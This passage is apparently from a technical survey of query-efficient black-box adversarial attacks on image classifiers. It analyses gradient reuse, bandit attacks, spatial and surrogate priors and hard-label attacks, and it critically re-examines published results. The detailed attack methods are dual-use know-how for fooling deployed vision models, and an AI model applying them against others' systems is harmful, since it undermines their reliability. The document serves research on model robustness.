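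### Why a high cosine may not be enough

The assumption of unrelated errors may fail because the attacker has just moved the picture along the old estimate, so any change in the gradient comes from that step. On a curved surface, the step may remove the part of the slope that made the direction useful.

A loss shaped like a round dome shows how bad this can be. If the attacker moves along the estimate to the highest point on that line, the slope along the line is zero there, so the old direction is perpendicular to the new gradient and its D is 0. The gradient has lost its component along that direction but is otherwise unchanged. If that component made up a share C of the old gradient's squared length, the cosine between the old and new gradients is √(1 − C), which is 0.9998 with 100 random directions on Inception v3. Reusing the old direction is useless on the dome, although by the formula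 for unrelated errors, gradients this similar would make reuse extremely valuable.

The cosine between the old estimate and the new gradient is more relevant to the gain, and it depends on how the loss curves along the attack's own steps. The cosine of 0.9 that Ilyas and colleagues measured along NES attacks is therefore not enough to establish a gain of 5.3.

Cheng and colleagues prove a lower bound on it. Their analysis minimises a function, but an attacker who maximises a loss can apply it by reversing the signs. Each step has length (1/L′) × the measured slope, where L′ is at least the smoothness constant L. Over that distance, the gradient can change by at most L × (1/L′) × the slope. In the worst case, the whole change opposes the direction of the step, and the slope along it falls to (1 − L/L′) times its old value. With C for the squared cosine of the previous estimate, as before,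 this gives

D ≥ (1 − L/L′)² × C

The proof also has to rule out a new gradient that is much longer than the old one, since extra length would reduce the cosine even if the slope along the old gradient stayed the same. It can do so because the total change in the gradient is limited, so lengthening the gradient in other directions leaves less change to reduce that slope.

The ratio L/L′ is the step size divided by 1/L, the step size with the largest guaranteed progress. At a step size of 1/L, the ratio is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, as on the dome. With steps a tenth as long, the old direction keeps at least 90% of its cosine. Cheng and colleagues say this explains why Meier and colleagues found past directions less useful at larger step sizes.

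L measures the sharpest curvature anywhere on the surface, in any direction. The curvature along most steps is probably lower, so the cosine similarity between the old direction and the new gradient should usually be higher than the bound guarantees.

### How reuse makes up for short steps

Short steps preserve the old direction but make less progress. For an estimate of given accuracy, a step at a fraction a = L/L′ of the optimal size makes 1 − (1 − a)² of the progress guaranteed at the optimal size. When s is small, the gain in squared cosine guaranteed by the bound on D roughly offsets this loss. Replacing r with 1 − a in the settled-state formula gives a gain of about 1/(1 − (1 − a)²), the reciprocal of the fraction of progress kept.

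| Step size as a fraction of the optimum | Progress per step at equal accuracy | Guaranteed gain in squared cosine from reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 50 |

In every row, the progress multiplied by the gain is about 1. After a settling period, an attacker who reuses old estimates at a tenth of the optimal step size can therefore expect at least about as much progress per step as the plain estimator guarantees at the optimal size. Reuse can make up for a smaller step in this way as long as the step is at least q/(d − 1) of the optimal size. At that lower limit, the proof still guarantees two thirds of that progress.

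The altered picture already contains the attacker's earlier gradient estimates, and their useful parts add up if the gradient keeps its direction. If the loss were perfectly linear, the attacker could take longer steps instead of reusing directions. Reuse moves the attack farther only along directions that still have a positive slope, and the attacker does not need to know L.

This matters because a black-box attacker doesn't know L, and finding a good step size takes queries. Even a known L would only describe the least smooth part of the surface. Cheng and colleagues tested this with an artificial function that is much smoother far from its minimum than near it. A step size that is safe everywhere is then smaller than necessary for most of the descent, and the method that reused old estimates reached the minimum faster than the one that didn't.

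They also compared step sizes on two standard 500-dimensional test functions, using 11 queries per step. The table's formula predicts that the plain method makes only 4% of its best progress per step when steps are 0.02 times the optimal size, and the method slowed down severely in the tests. With reuse, steps that short performed at least about as well as the plain method at its optimal step size.

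### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Cheng and colleagues call the method with reuse History-PRGF and prove that it converges. For a convex function, which has no local minima apart from its global one, the expected gap to the minimum after T steps is at most

(32/q + 2) × 2L(d/q)R² / (T − d/q + 1)

with d/q rounded up to a whole number. R is the largest distance from the minimum to any point at least as good as the starting point. The theorem allows any step size between q/(d − 1) times the optimum and the optimum itself. The plain estimator at its optimal step size has the bound 2L(d/q)R²/(T + 1).

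Apart from the delay of d/q steps, the bounds differ only by the factor 32/q + 2, which is 3.6 for q = 20. The theorem therefore shows that reuse is at most a constant factor slower than the plain method at the plain method's best step size. It does not show that reuse is faster there. Reuse keeps its guarantee over a wide range of step sizes for which the plain method's guarantee gets much worse.

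For a strongly convex function, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount τ in every direction, both methods close the gap exponentially. The bound for the plain method at its optimal step size shrinks as exp(−(q/d)(τ/L)T). The bound for History-PRGF has an exponent a tenth as large and an extra factor of 2, so reaching the same guarantee could take more than ten times as many steps. Cheng and colleagues consider the constants loose, and in their experiments History-PRGF often did no worse than the plain method at its best.

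The delay is more serious for an attacker. The convex theorem applies only after d/q steps, which take at least d queries because each step uses q random directions. That is enough queries to measure the whole gradient once, one pixel value at a time. On Inception v3, the theorem would apply only after about 270,000 queries, and most of the NES attacks described earlier would have succeeded long before then.

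The theorems also assume exact slopes and no limit on how far the input can move, whereas an attacker works with finite differences and a perturbation budget. A network's loss is not convex either. The guaranteed progress of a single step and the lower bound on D hold without convexity and need only a smooth function, but even smoothness is a strong assumption for ReLU networks, which have no finite L.

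### The test on MNIST

Cheng and colleagues tested the method in targeted attacks on 500 MNIST digits, which are 28 by 28 greyscale images, so d = 784. They attacked a small convolutional network from a set of programming examples, using 20 random directions per step and an l2 budget of 3.514, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their loss was the raw score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class, so an attack succeeded once the loss became positive. Inside a linear region, the gradient of this loss stays constant as long as the highest-scoring other class stays the same, which favours reuse.

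The researchers used the actual change to the picture after projection into the budget as the prior, rather than the raw estimate, which might have pointed outside the permitted region.

The table gives the median number of queries at three step sizes. RGF is the plain random-direction estimator. ARS (accelerated random search) speeds up convergence by combining two sequences of points, and History-PARS is the version of ARS that reuses old estimates.

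| Method | Step size 0.2 | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 777 | 1,596 | not reported |
| History-PRGF | 484 | 572 | 704 |
| ARS | 735 | 1,386 | not reported |
| History-PARS | 484 | 550 | 726 |

Reusing a direction cut the median number of queries by 38% at a step size of 0.2 and by 64% at 0.1. Halving the step size doubled the queries for RGF but raised them by only 18% for History-PRGF. Even at 0.05, History-PRGF needed fewer queries than RGF at 0.2.

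Each median is a whole multiple of the number of queries per step. RGF uses 21 queries per step, one at the current picture and 20 along random directions, and History-PRGF uses one more for the old direction. The medians therefore correspond to 37 steps for RGF and 22 for History-PRGF at a step size of 0.2, and to 76 and 26 at 0.1. They leave out one query per step that checks whether the attack has succeeded. Including it would raise the medians at 0.2 from 777 and 484 to 814 and 506, which hardly changes the saving.

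The step counts allow a rough check of the theory. If the loss has to rise by the same amount in every attack, and each step raises it in proportion to the squared cosine, the observed savings imply that the old direction kept about 66% of its cosine from one step to the next at a step size of 0.2, and about 84% at 0.1. Halving the step therefore roughly halved the drop in cosine, from 34% to 16%, as the factor 1 − L/L′ would suggest. If another halving reduced the drop to 8% and again doubled the number of steps the plain method needs, History-PRGF would need about 31 steps at 0.05. The reported median corresponds to 32. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because the calculation ignores the budget and treats the gradient's length as constant.

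Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results at small step sizes to the roughness of the loss surface. The slow start of reuse probably contributes too. In the same rough calculation, the attack loses the equivalent of about five steps at a step size of 0.05 while the reused direction becomes more accurate, but less than one at 0.2. The convergence theorem can't confirm either explanation, because it applies only after 40 steps and the median attack with reuse had finished by then.

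Acceleration made little difference. ARS was slightly better than RGF, and with reuse the accelerated and unaccelerated methods performed about equally. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attacks were too short for acceleration to help, or that its advantage does not carry over to non-convex losses. ARS needs an estimate that equals the true gradient on average. PRGF's estimate does not, because it captures the whole component along the old direction but only a small share of the rest. History-PARS corrects this by multiplying the random part by (d − 1)/q in one of its two sequences.

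Raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.2 cut RGF's queries by about half, but the paper gives no result for RGF above 0.2. If longer steps would have reduced them further, the 38% saving overstates the advantage over a well-tuned plain attack. The paper also reports no failure rates for these attacks, and long steps might succeed quickly on some pictures but fail on others.

The result also comes from a low-dimensional problem. On an MNIST digit, 20 random directions capture about 2.6% of the gradient's squared length at every step, so even a plain attack can succeed within 37 steps. On an Inception v3 input, the same number of directions captures less than 0.01%. A good prior would therefore help the plain attack far more, but an attacker who starts without one also needs many more steps to build it.

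## The bandit attack and what its experiments isolate

Reusing an old direction saved many queries in the MNIST attacks, but an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested reuse on ImageNet photographs, where d is more than 300 times larger. Their attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it after every two queries. They ran it with and without the spatial prior, and the results show roughly how many queries the attack saves on images of this size by carrying the estimate from one step to the next.

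### A guess that carries over

The method comes from bandit optimization, in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only that action's loss. The losses can change between rounds, so a good player keeps a record of what they learned in earlier rounds. In the attack, the action is a guess at the gradient, and its loss is minus the inner product of the guess and the true gradient. The record is a vector v, which also serves as the guess.

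The attacker sets v to zero at the start of each photograph. In each round, the attacker draws a random vector u of length about 1 and queries the classifier at two points on opposite sides of the current guess:

x + h(v + δu) and x + h(v − δu)

Here h is the finite-difference distance, and δ controls how far apart the two points are. The difference between the two losses gives a correction Δ, and a learning rate α determines how much of it the attacker adds to v:

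Δ = [f(x + h(v + δu)) − f(x + h(v − δu))] / (hδ) × u

v(new) = v + αΔ

For an l2 budget, the attacker then moves the picture a fixed distance η along the guess and projects it back into the budget:

x(new) = Π(x + η v / ‖v‖)

The next round starts from the altered picture with the same v, and this is how the attack uses the time-dependent prior. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would push v away from the gradient, so the formula above reverses the sign. The pseudocode also moves the picture before correcting v, which cannot work in the first round because v is still zero.)

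If the loss is linear between the two query points, their losses differ by 2hδ times the inner product of g and u. The correction is then 2⟨g, u⟩u, which no longer depends on v. Apart from the constant factor, this is an NES estimate from a single random direction. The vector v is therefore a sum of many such estimates, made at successive pictures. If the gradient stayed the same, v after T rounds would be about as accurate as an NES estimate from T directions at one picture, with a cosine of about

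√(T / (T + d))

On Inception v3, this is 0.05 after 607 rounds (1,214 queries), compared with 0.014 for a fresh NES estimate from 100 queries. It is still only 0.14 after 10,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues plotted the actual cosine between the guess and the true gradient, averaged over 100 images, and reported that their attack beat NES on this measure under both budgets. The plots' scales are marked only up to 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.2 for l2, so even the better guesses were far from the true direction.

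In the l2 version, a correction added to v in the first round counts as much as an equally large one from the latest round, even if the gradient has changed direction since. History-PRGF avoids this problem by measuring the slope along the old direction at every step. The bandit attack is partly protected if it maximizes the cross-entropy loss, because the gradient usually gets larger as the classifier becomes less confident, which makes later corrections larger so that they outweigh the earlier ones.

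The paper's definition of the bandit loss divides the guess v by its length, but its pseudocode does not. With the division, the loss depends only on v's direction, so its slope along v is zero. The corrections would then only turn v, and they would shrink as v got longer, making an old guess harder to change.

For an l-infinity budget, every entry of v stays between −1 and 1. The attacker converts each entry to p = (v + 1)/2, multiplies p by exp(αΔ) and 1 − p by exp(−αΔ), rescales the two so that they add up to 1, and converts p back. Starting from zero, repeated updates of this kind give

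v = tanh(α × the sum of all corrections)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. The attacker then changes each number in the picture by η in the direction of the sign of v, which is the sign of the summed corrections.

### One round in two dimensions

In a small example, an image consists of two numbers, the loss is 1 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The current guess is v = (1, 0), so its cosine with the gradient is 0.6. The attacker draws u = (−0.6, 0.8) and uses h = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

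The first query adds 0.1 × (0.7, 0.4) = (0.07, 0.04) to the picture, and the loss there is 1 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 1.37. The second adds 0.1 × (1.3, −0.4) = (0.13, −0.04), where the loss is 1 + 0.39 − 0.16 = 1.23. The difference is 0.14, and dividing it by hδ = 0.05 gives 2.8. The correction is therefore

Δ = 2.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.68, 2.24)

and the new guess is (1, 0) + 0.1 × (−1.68, 2.24) = (0.832, 0.224). Its cosine with the gradient is 0.79. A step of length 0.2 along the new guess raises the loss by 0.79, compared with 0.60 along the old guess and 1.00 along the true gradient.

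If the attacker had drawn −u instead, the measured slope would also have changed sign and the correction would have been the same. If u had been perpendicular to the gradient, both queries would have returned the same loss and v would not have changed. On an ImageNet picture, almost every draw is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the guess improves only through many small corrections.

### Adding the spatial prior

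To use the spatial prior, Ilyas and colleagues gave v one entry for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels in each colour channel. Both v and u then have about 7,500 entries on Inception v3. The attacker copies each entry to all the pixels in its tile before adding v or u to the picture. The rest of the attack stays the same, and tiling takes no extra queries.

With 36 times fewer dimensions, each random direction captures on average 36 times as large a share of the tiled gradient's squared length. A tiled guess can't reproduce differences within a tile, however. If the tiled gradient has a cosine of c with the full one, tiling multiplies the expected squared cosine of an estimate from a few directions by

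36 × c²

Tiling leaves the accuracy of the estimate unchanged at c = 1/6, which is about the value expected if the gradient values of neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Tiling therefore does not reduce accuracy on average when the gradient has no spatial structure, and any similarity between neighbouring gradient values makes the estimate more accurate.

### The ImageNet comparison

The main experiment used untargeted attacks against Inception v3 on 10,000 random ImageNet images. An attack failed if it had not changed the label after 10,000 queries. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the budget was 0.05 for l-infinity attacks and 5.0 for l2 attacks.

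| Budget | Attack | Mean queries, own successes | Failure rate | Mean queries, images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| l-infinity | Bandit, time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| l-infinity | Bandit, time and spatial priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| l2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| l2 | Bandit, time prior | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| l2 | Bandit, time and spatial priors | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

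Each attack's mean query count covers only the images it fooled, so comparing the means is misleading. Under the l-infinity budget, the attack with the time prior fooled 88.4% of the images with a mean of 1,781 queries, while NES fooled 77.8% with a mean of 1,735. If the attack with the time prior fooled every image that NES did, it took about 5,900 queries on each of the other 10.6%. NES used its full 10,000 queries on those images and failed, but they do not count towards its mean.

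The last column compares the attacks on the same images. The time prior alone reduced the mean number of queries by 30% under l-infinity and 18% under l2, compared with NES. Adding the spatial prior reduced the remaining queries by 42% and 59%, for a total reduction of 59% and 66%. Each prior accounted for about half of the total reduction under l-infinity, while the spatial prior accounted for nearly three quarters under l2.

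This subset probably understates the reduction in queries, because it excludes images on which NES was merely unlucky. Another way to compare the attacks is to include every image and count each failure as 10,000 queries. Under l-infinity, the average per image is then about 3,570 queries for NES, 2,730 with the time prior and 1,530 with both priors. Under l2, it is about 5,370, 4,910 and 3,120. The time prior alone thus reduced queries by 23% under l-infinity and 8% under l2. These figures depend on the query limit, since a higher limit would make each failure count as more queries.

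The text of *Prior Convictions* overstates some of these results. Ilyas and colleagues write that, with both priors, their attack fails six times less often than NES under l-infinity and three times less often under l2, but the failure rates in their table give ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. They also say it is five times as query-efficient under l2 on the images NES fooled, but the table gives 2.9. The survey by Bhambri and colleagues repeats the failure rates but swaps the two norms.

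In the same paper, they also compared the bandit attack with AutoZOOM under a different l2 limit, running the bandit attack until it had fooled the classifier on every image. It took 4,455 queries on average with the time prior alone and 2,297 with tiling added. Both averages therefore cover the same images, and the 48% saving from tiling is similar to its savings in the main experiment. This test didn't include NES, so it can't be used to check how much the time prior saves.

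### How much of the saving comes from reuse

The two attacks behind the 30% and 18% savings differ in more than whether they reuse old estimates. NES used 100 queries per step under l-infinity and 10 under l2, while the bandit attack used two per step under both. With the same number of queries, the bandit attack therefore took 50 times as many steps under l-infinity and 5 times as many under l2. Some of the saving may come from these more frequent steps. The saving was larger under l-infinity, where the difference in steps was also larger, but two cases are too few to establish a connection.

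Frequent moves also mean more queries to check whether the attack has succeeded. The correction takes two queries per round, but the attacker also needs the current picture's label to know when to stop. If the published totals leave out this check, as those of Cheng and colleagues do, checking in every round would add 50% to the bandit attack's queries, but only 1% to those of NES under l-infinity and 10% under l2. The time-only attack would then need about 1,820 queries to NES's 1,750 under l-infinity, and 3,630 to 3,230 under l2, and would lose its advantage. An attacker could keep most of the advantage by checking the label less often, for example in every tenth round.

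Ilyas and colleagues chose the settings for each attack with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. For NES, they list only the number of queries per step and the step size. The original NES attack also used momentum, a simple way to reuse earlier gradient estimates. If the baseline ran without momentum, adding it to NES might achieve part of the saving.

The comparison between the two bandit versions is cleaner because the paper lists one set of bandit settings for each budget, and only the tile size is specific to one version. But if the researchers chose the other settings to suit the attack with tiling, the time-only attack ran at a disadvantage, and the time prior may account for more of the total saving than it appears to in the table.

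It is also unclear which settings produced the l-infinity results. The version Ilyas and colleagues published at ICLR 2019 lists 0.01 for both h and δ, which puts the two query points in the time-only attack about 0.0002 apart in l2 distance. Another version lists h = 0.1 and δ = 1.0, which puts them about 0.2 apart, but reports identical results. This thousandfold difference could matter a lot, because widely spaced queries average out local fluctuations in the loss, while closely spaced ones need very precise scores.

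These confounds also make it hard to compare the results with theory. If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the formula for reusing one direction predicts that the loss will eventually rise 2.3 times as fast with steps of equal length. A 30% saving corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.4 times. The formula may overestimate the speedup, or the bandit update may use old information less effectively than History-PRGF does, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

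### Other networks

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 and VGG16, but only with NES and the bandit attack with both priors, so these tests do not show how much the time prior contributes on its own. The query counts below are means over the images on which NES succeeded.

| Budget | Network | Queries, NES | Queries, both priors | Failures, NES | Failures, both priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
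| l-infinity | Inception v3 | 1,735 | 703 | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 1,397 | 594 | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| l-infinity | VGG16 | 764 | 339 | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| l2 | Inception v3 | 2,938 | 999 | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 2,193 | 1,195 | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| l2 | VGG16 | 1,244 | 1,219 | 11.6% | 17.2% |

Under l-infinity, the bandit attack used 56% to 59% fewer queries than NES on all three networks. Under l2, the reduction was 66% on Inception v3, 46% on ResNet-50 and 2% on VGG16, where the bandit attack also failed more often than NES. The paper nevertheless describes the bandit attack as consistently better.

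The settings may be responsible. Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry (2018) tuned both NES and the bandit attack on Inception v3 and did not adjust them for the other networks. Their released code, *blackbox bandits*, also uses these settings by default. Since neither attack was adjusted, this explanation works only if the bandit attack is more sensitive to its settings than NES is.

In the l2 attacks on VGG16, the bandit attack averaged 594 queries over all its successes but 1,219 on the images that NES fooled, even though those images should be easier, if anything. The second mean probably includes the bandit attack's failures.

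The mean of 1,219 queries appears to cover more than the images on which both attacks succeeded. Given their failure rates of 11.6% and 17.2%, both must have succeeded on at least 71.2% of the images. If the mean covered only these, they would contribute at least 868 queries per image, averaged over the whole test set, but all the bandit attack's successes contribute only 492. The difference makes sense if NES succeeded and the bandit attack failed on at least 6% of the test images, and each failure counted as about 10,000 queries. The same explanation fits a smaller discrepancy for ResNet-50.

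On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack with both priors used 56% to 70% fewer queries than NES on the images where NES succeeded. The failure rate fell from 22% to 0.6% on Inception v3, from 31% to 12% on ResNet-50 and from 27% to 18% on VGG16.

The researchers had enlarged these pictures from 32 × 32 pixels to as much as 299 × 299 and used tiles ten pixels wide. On the largest pictures, one tile covers about one pixel of the original, so neighbouring pixels within a tile are nearly identical. These conditions are unusually favourable to the spatial prior, and the test again has no time-only version.

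### Reruns by other researchers

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) introduces a different kind of attack and compares it with NES and the bandit attack with both priors. All the tests used l-infinity budgets. For the untargeted ImageNet test with a budget of 0.05, the researchers got up-to-date bandit settings from Ilyas and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 target was an adversarially trained network, and the target in the other tests was Inception v3. "Shared mean" is the mean number of queries on images that NES attacked successfully.

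| Test and budget | Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Shared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, 0.05 | NES | 80.3% | 900 | 1,660 |
| | Bandit | 94.9% | 286 | 603 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 0.03 | NES | 74.8% | 1,200 | 2,049 |
| | Bandit | 91.3% | 520 | 774 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 0.01 | NES | 48.2% | 3,000 | 3,598 |
| | Bandit | 72.4% | 1,374 | 1,052 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 8/255 | NES | 29.5% | 900 | 2,872 |
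| | Bandit | 38.6% | 459 | 520 |
| ImageNet, targeted, 0.05 | NES | 99.7% | 12,650 | 16,284 |
| | Bandit | 92.3% | 18,642 | 26,421 |

In the rerun with a budget of 0.05, the saving on the images NES fooled was 64%, close to the 59% in the original l-infinity result from *Prior Convictions*. The medians are far below the means because a minority of difficult images take thousands of queries. The saving was 71% at the smallest budget and 82% on the adversarially trained network. Such a network's gradients may be more similar between nearby inputs, which would help an attack reuse them, but this test does not separate that effect from the effect of the spatial prior.

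In targeted attacks, the bandit attack needed 62% more queries than NES and failed more often. Ilyas and colleagues had not published settings for this case, so the researchers tuned the learning rate and the image step size themselves, and other settings might have worked better. In a separate test on untargeted ImageNet attacks, varying δ, h and the tile size considerably changed the bandit attack's success rate and number of queries. This makes it more plausible that poorly suited settings also explain the VGG16 result.

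*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) later compared NES and the bandit attack on four networks and found similar success rates. The bandit attack's mean query count was 20% to 41% lower on all four, but its median was higher on two, at 773 queries against 586 on VGG and 862 against 596 on SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network. On those two networks, it therefore saved queries on difficult images but needed more on a typical image. This could happen if the stored guess takes many rounds to become useful, since NES may succeed on an easy image before then.

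Results against AutoZOOM also vary between studies. Ilyas and colleagues found that their attack with both priors needed less than a sixth of AutoZOOM's queries on Inception v3, but AutoZOOM needed fewer queries in all four untargeted tests by Du and colleagues described earlier.

None of these reruns includes a separate result for the time prior. The MNIST test by Cheng and colleagues isolates the effect of reuse better than the ImageNet comparison does, because RGF and History-PRGF differ mainly in the extra query along the old direction. However, the MNIST test used images with far fewer dimensions.

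## Later attacks that use earlier directions or other models

The MNIST test of History-PRGF showed that reusing a direction can save queries in a score-based attack with short steps. Many newer attacks take longer steps or use only the model's predicted labels. A hard-label attacker cannot compute a loss, so in some attacks the gradient instead describes which way the decision boundary faces, and in others it describes how the distance to the boundary changes with the direction of travel.

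### Steps along the decision boundary

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), published in 2020, works at the boundary. A targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the picture under attack, keeping the target label throughout. At each step the current picture x lies on the boundary. The attacker adds B small random changes δu, where each u has length 1, and records φ = 1 if the label is still the target class and φ = −1 if it is not. The estimate is

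ĝ = (1/B) × the sum of φ(x + δu) u

This approximates the direction in which the target class's lead over the other classes grows fastest. The attacker steps in that direction, then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line towards the picture under attack.

In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients of HSJA on 50 ImageNet images. The gradients were not very similar during the first 50 steps but became more similar later. The plot's scale ends at 0.7, so even the later averages were below the 0.9 measured along NES attacks.

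The length of the steps probably explains this. In the settings of Liu and colleagues, the length of step t is the remaining distance to the original picture divided by √t. The first step equals the full remaining distance, and the fiftieth is about a seventh of the distance remaining at that point. A score-based attack starts at the original picture and takes short steps from the beginning.

### Turning away from an exhausted direction

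Liu and colleagues first tried adding the average of recent estimates to the new one, which made the attack worse. They argue that HSJA moves as far as it can along each estimate, leaving nothing more to gain in that direction. The round dome described earlier is an extreme case, since after a step to the highest point on a line, the slope along that line is zero.

Their attack, DBA-GP, subtracts old directions instead. Let n be the new estimate, scaled to length 1. The attacker looks at the last five estimates and selects those made at pictures close to the current one whose cosine with n exceeds 0.1. Their sum, scaled to length 1, is p. The attacker then moves along

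2n − p

or along n if no earlier estimate qualifies.

If the new gradient has no component along p, the best correction removes the part of n that lies along p. The rule does this only when the cosine between n and p is 0.5. At a cosine of 0.1 it removes too much, and the result has a cosine of −0.37 with p. If n and p are identical, the rule changes nothing, although Liu and colleagues designed it for very similar estimates. The result always stays within 30 degrees of n.

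DBA-GP also uses a spatial prior. It smooths each random change by averaging neighbouring values, but only across pixels of similar brightness. In another 50 ImageNet pictures, neighbouring gradient values had the same sign less often when the two pixels differed more in brightness.

The ablation, which removes one component at a time, used MNIST and up to 5,000 queries. Either prior alone brought the altered picture closer to the target picture than using neither, and both together worked best. Adding old estimates was worse than using no prior. The paper plots these results as curves without giving the numbers, so the ranking of the versions is better supported than the size of any gain.

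The MNIST result for old directions may not hold for larger images. The formula for label-based estimates given below predicts a cosine of about 0.08 between two MNIST estimates of an unchanged gradient, each from 100 labels, and some pairs exceed the threshold of 0.1 by chance. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the expected cosine is about 0.0004, so the rule would almost never apply without smoothing. Smoothing leaves each random change with far fewer independent values, which makes larger cosines possible. The time-dependent prior in DBA-GP therefore relies on its spatial prior on ImageNet.

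On 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, DBA-GP reached a mean squared difference of 0.0025 from the target picture after 5,000 queries against ResNet-50. HSJA reached 0.0081, and QEBA, which adds a spatial prior to HSJA, reached 0.0064. Against VGG16, DBA-GP again had the lowest average, but both it and QEBA brought 36% of pictures below a difference of 0.001. Since DBA-GP and QEBA also differ in how they smooth, these results do not show how much the old directions contributed.

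### A gradient from another model

A surrogate prior avoids the problem of long steps, because the attacker computes it afresh at every picture. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, built the score-based attack P-RGF on this idea. It preceded the PRGF estimator described earlier, which measures the slope along the prior separately. P-RGF instead tilts every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient v:

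u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) ξ

Here v has length 1, and ξ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. The attacker measures the slope along each of q such directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. With λ = 1, the sampled directions depend only on the surrogate.

The best λ depends on the cosine α between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. To estimate α, the attacker measures the slope along v and divides it by an estimate of the gradient's length. That length comes from the slopes along ten random directions, and the attacker updates it only every tenth step. The best λ reaches 1 when

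α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (d + 2q − 2)

For Inception v3 and q = 50, P-RGF follows the surrogate alone once the cosine exceeds just 0.019, which saves the 50 queries. The later PRGF estimator can combine the surrogate with random directions, and 50 of them would raise the cosine from 0.019 to about 0.024.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

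| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no prior | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| Bandit, time prior | 1,560 (92.4%) | 584 (94.0%) | 1,076 (96.2%) |
| P-RGF, surrogate prior | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| RGF, spatial prior | 910 (99.1%) | 372 (100%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| Bandit, time and spatial priors | 874 (97.2%) | 278 (94.9%) | 512 (96.8%) |
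| P-RGF, surrogate and spatial priors | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the bandit attack with the time prior averages about 2,200 queries on Inception v3, compared with about 1,510 for plain RGF and 920 for P-RGF. The order is the same on the other two networks. Using the surrogate therefore reduced plain RGF's query count by 39% to 57%, while the bandit attack's stored guess gave no advantage over starting afresh.

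This counts against the bandit attack, but reusing earlier directions could still help. The l2 budget for Inception v3 was 16.4, more than three times the 5.0 in *Prior Convictions*, and settings that suited the smaller budget may have been poor for the larger one. RGF and the bandit attack also update the image differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reusing the old direction.

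P-RGF's measurements also show that the surrogate's gradient becomes less similar to the true one as the attack proceeds, and that the best λ falls as the similarity does. This may be because the part of the gradient that the two models share shrinks as the attack follows it.

### Surrogates when only the label is visible

The second kind of hard-label attack searches for the direction θ in which the original picture has to move the shortest distance before the attack succeeds. Measuring this distance takes a binary search with many queries, but checking whether a slightly different direction has a shorter distance takes only one, because the attacker can move the picture the old distance in the new direction and read the label.

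Sign-OPT, from 2020, uses these one-query checks. It adds up random directions, each with a plus or minus sign according to whether the distance grew or shrank. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, prove that with q perpendicular directions the expected squared cosine between this estimate and the gradient is

(1/d) × ((2/π)(q − 1) + 1)

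For large q, this is about 64% of the q/d that exact slopes would give. Using only the signs makes the estimate less accurate but avoids a binary search for every direction.

To obtain a prior, the attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along the same ray. The distance to that boundary comes from a binary search, so its gradient cannot be computed directly. Ma and colleagues take the gradient of the difference between the surrogate's class scores at the boundary point, holding the distance fixed, and prove that the result is parallel to the gradient they need. These steps require no queries to the target.

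Their first attack, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's direction like one more random direction and measures only its sign. As a result, a very good prior can make the estimate worse. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, plain Sign-OPT has an expected cosine of about 0.20, but a perfect prior would lower it to 0.07 because it would get the same weight as each of the 199 other directions. In this example, the prior helps only if its cosine is between about 0.014 and 0.611.

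Prior-OPT corrects the weighting. It first combines the random directions into a single vector w using their signs, then uses binary searches to measure the slopes along w and along the prior p:

estimate = (slope along p) × p + (slope along w) × w

Both vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²) × ((2/π)(q − 2) + 1) / (d − 1)

This is the earlier formula for one old direction and many random ones, reduced by the loss from using signs. An attack can take a direction and a slope from each of several surrogates.

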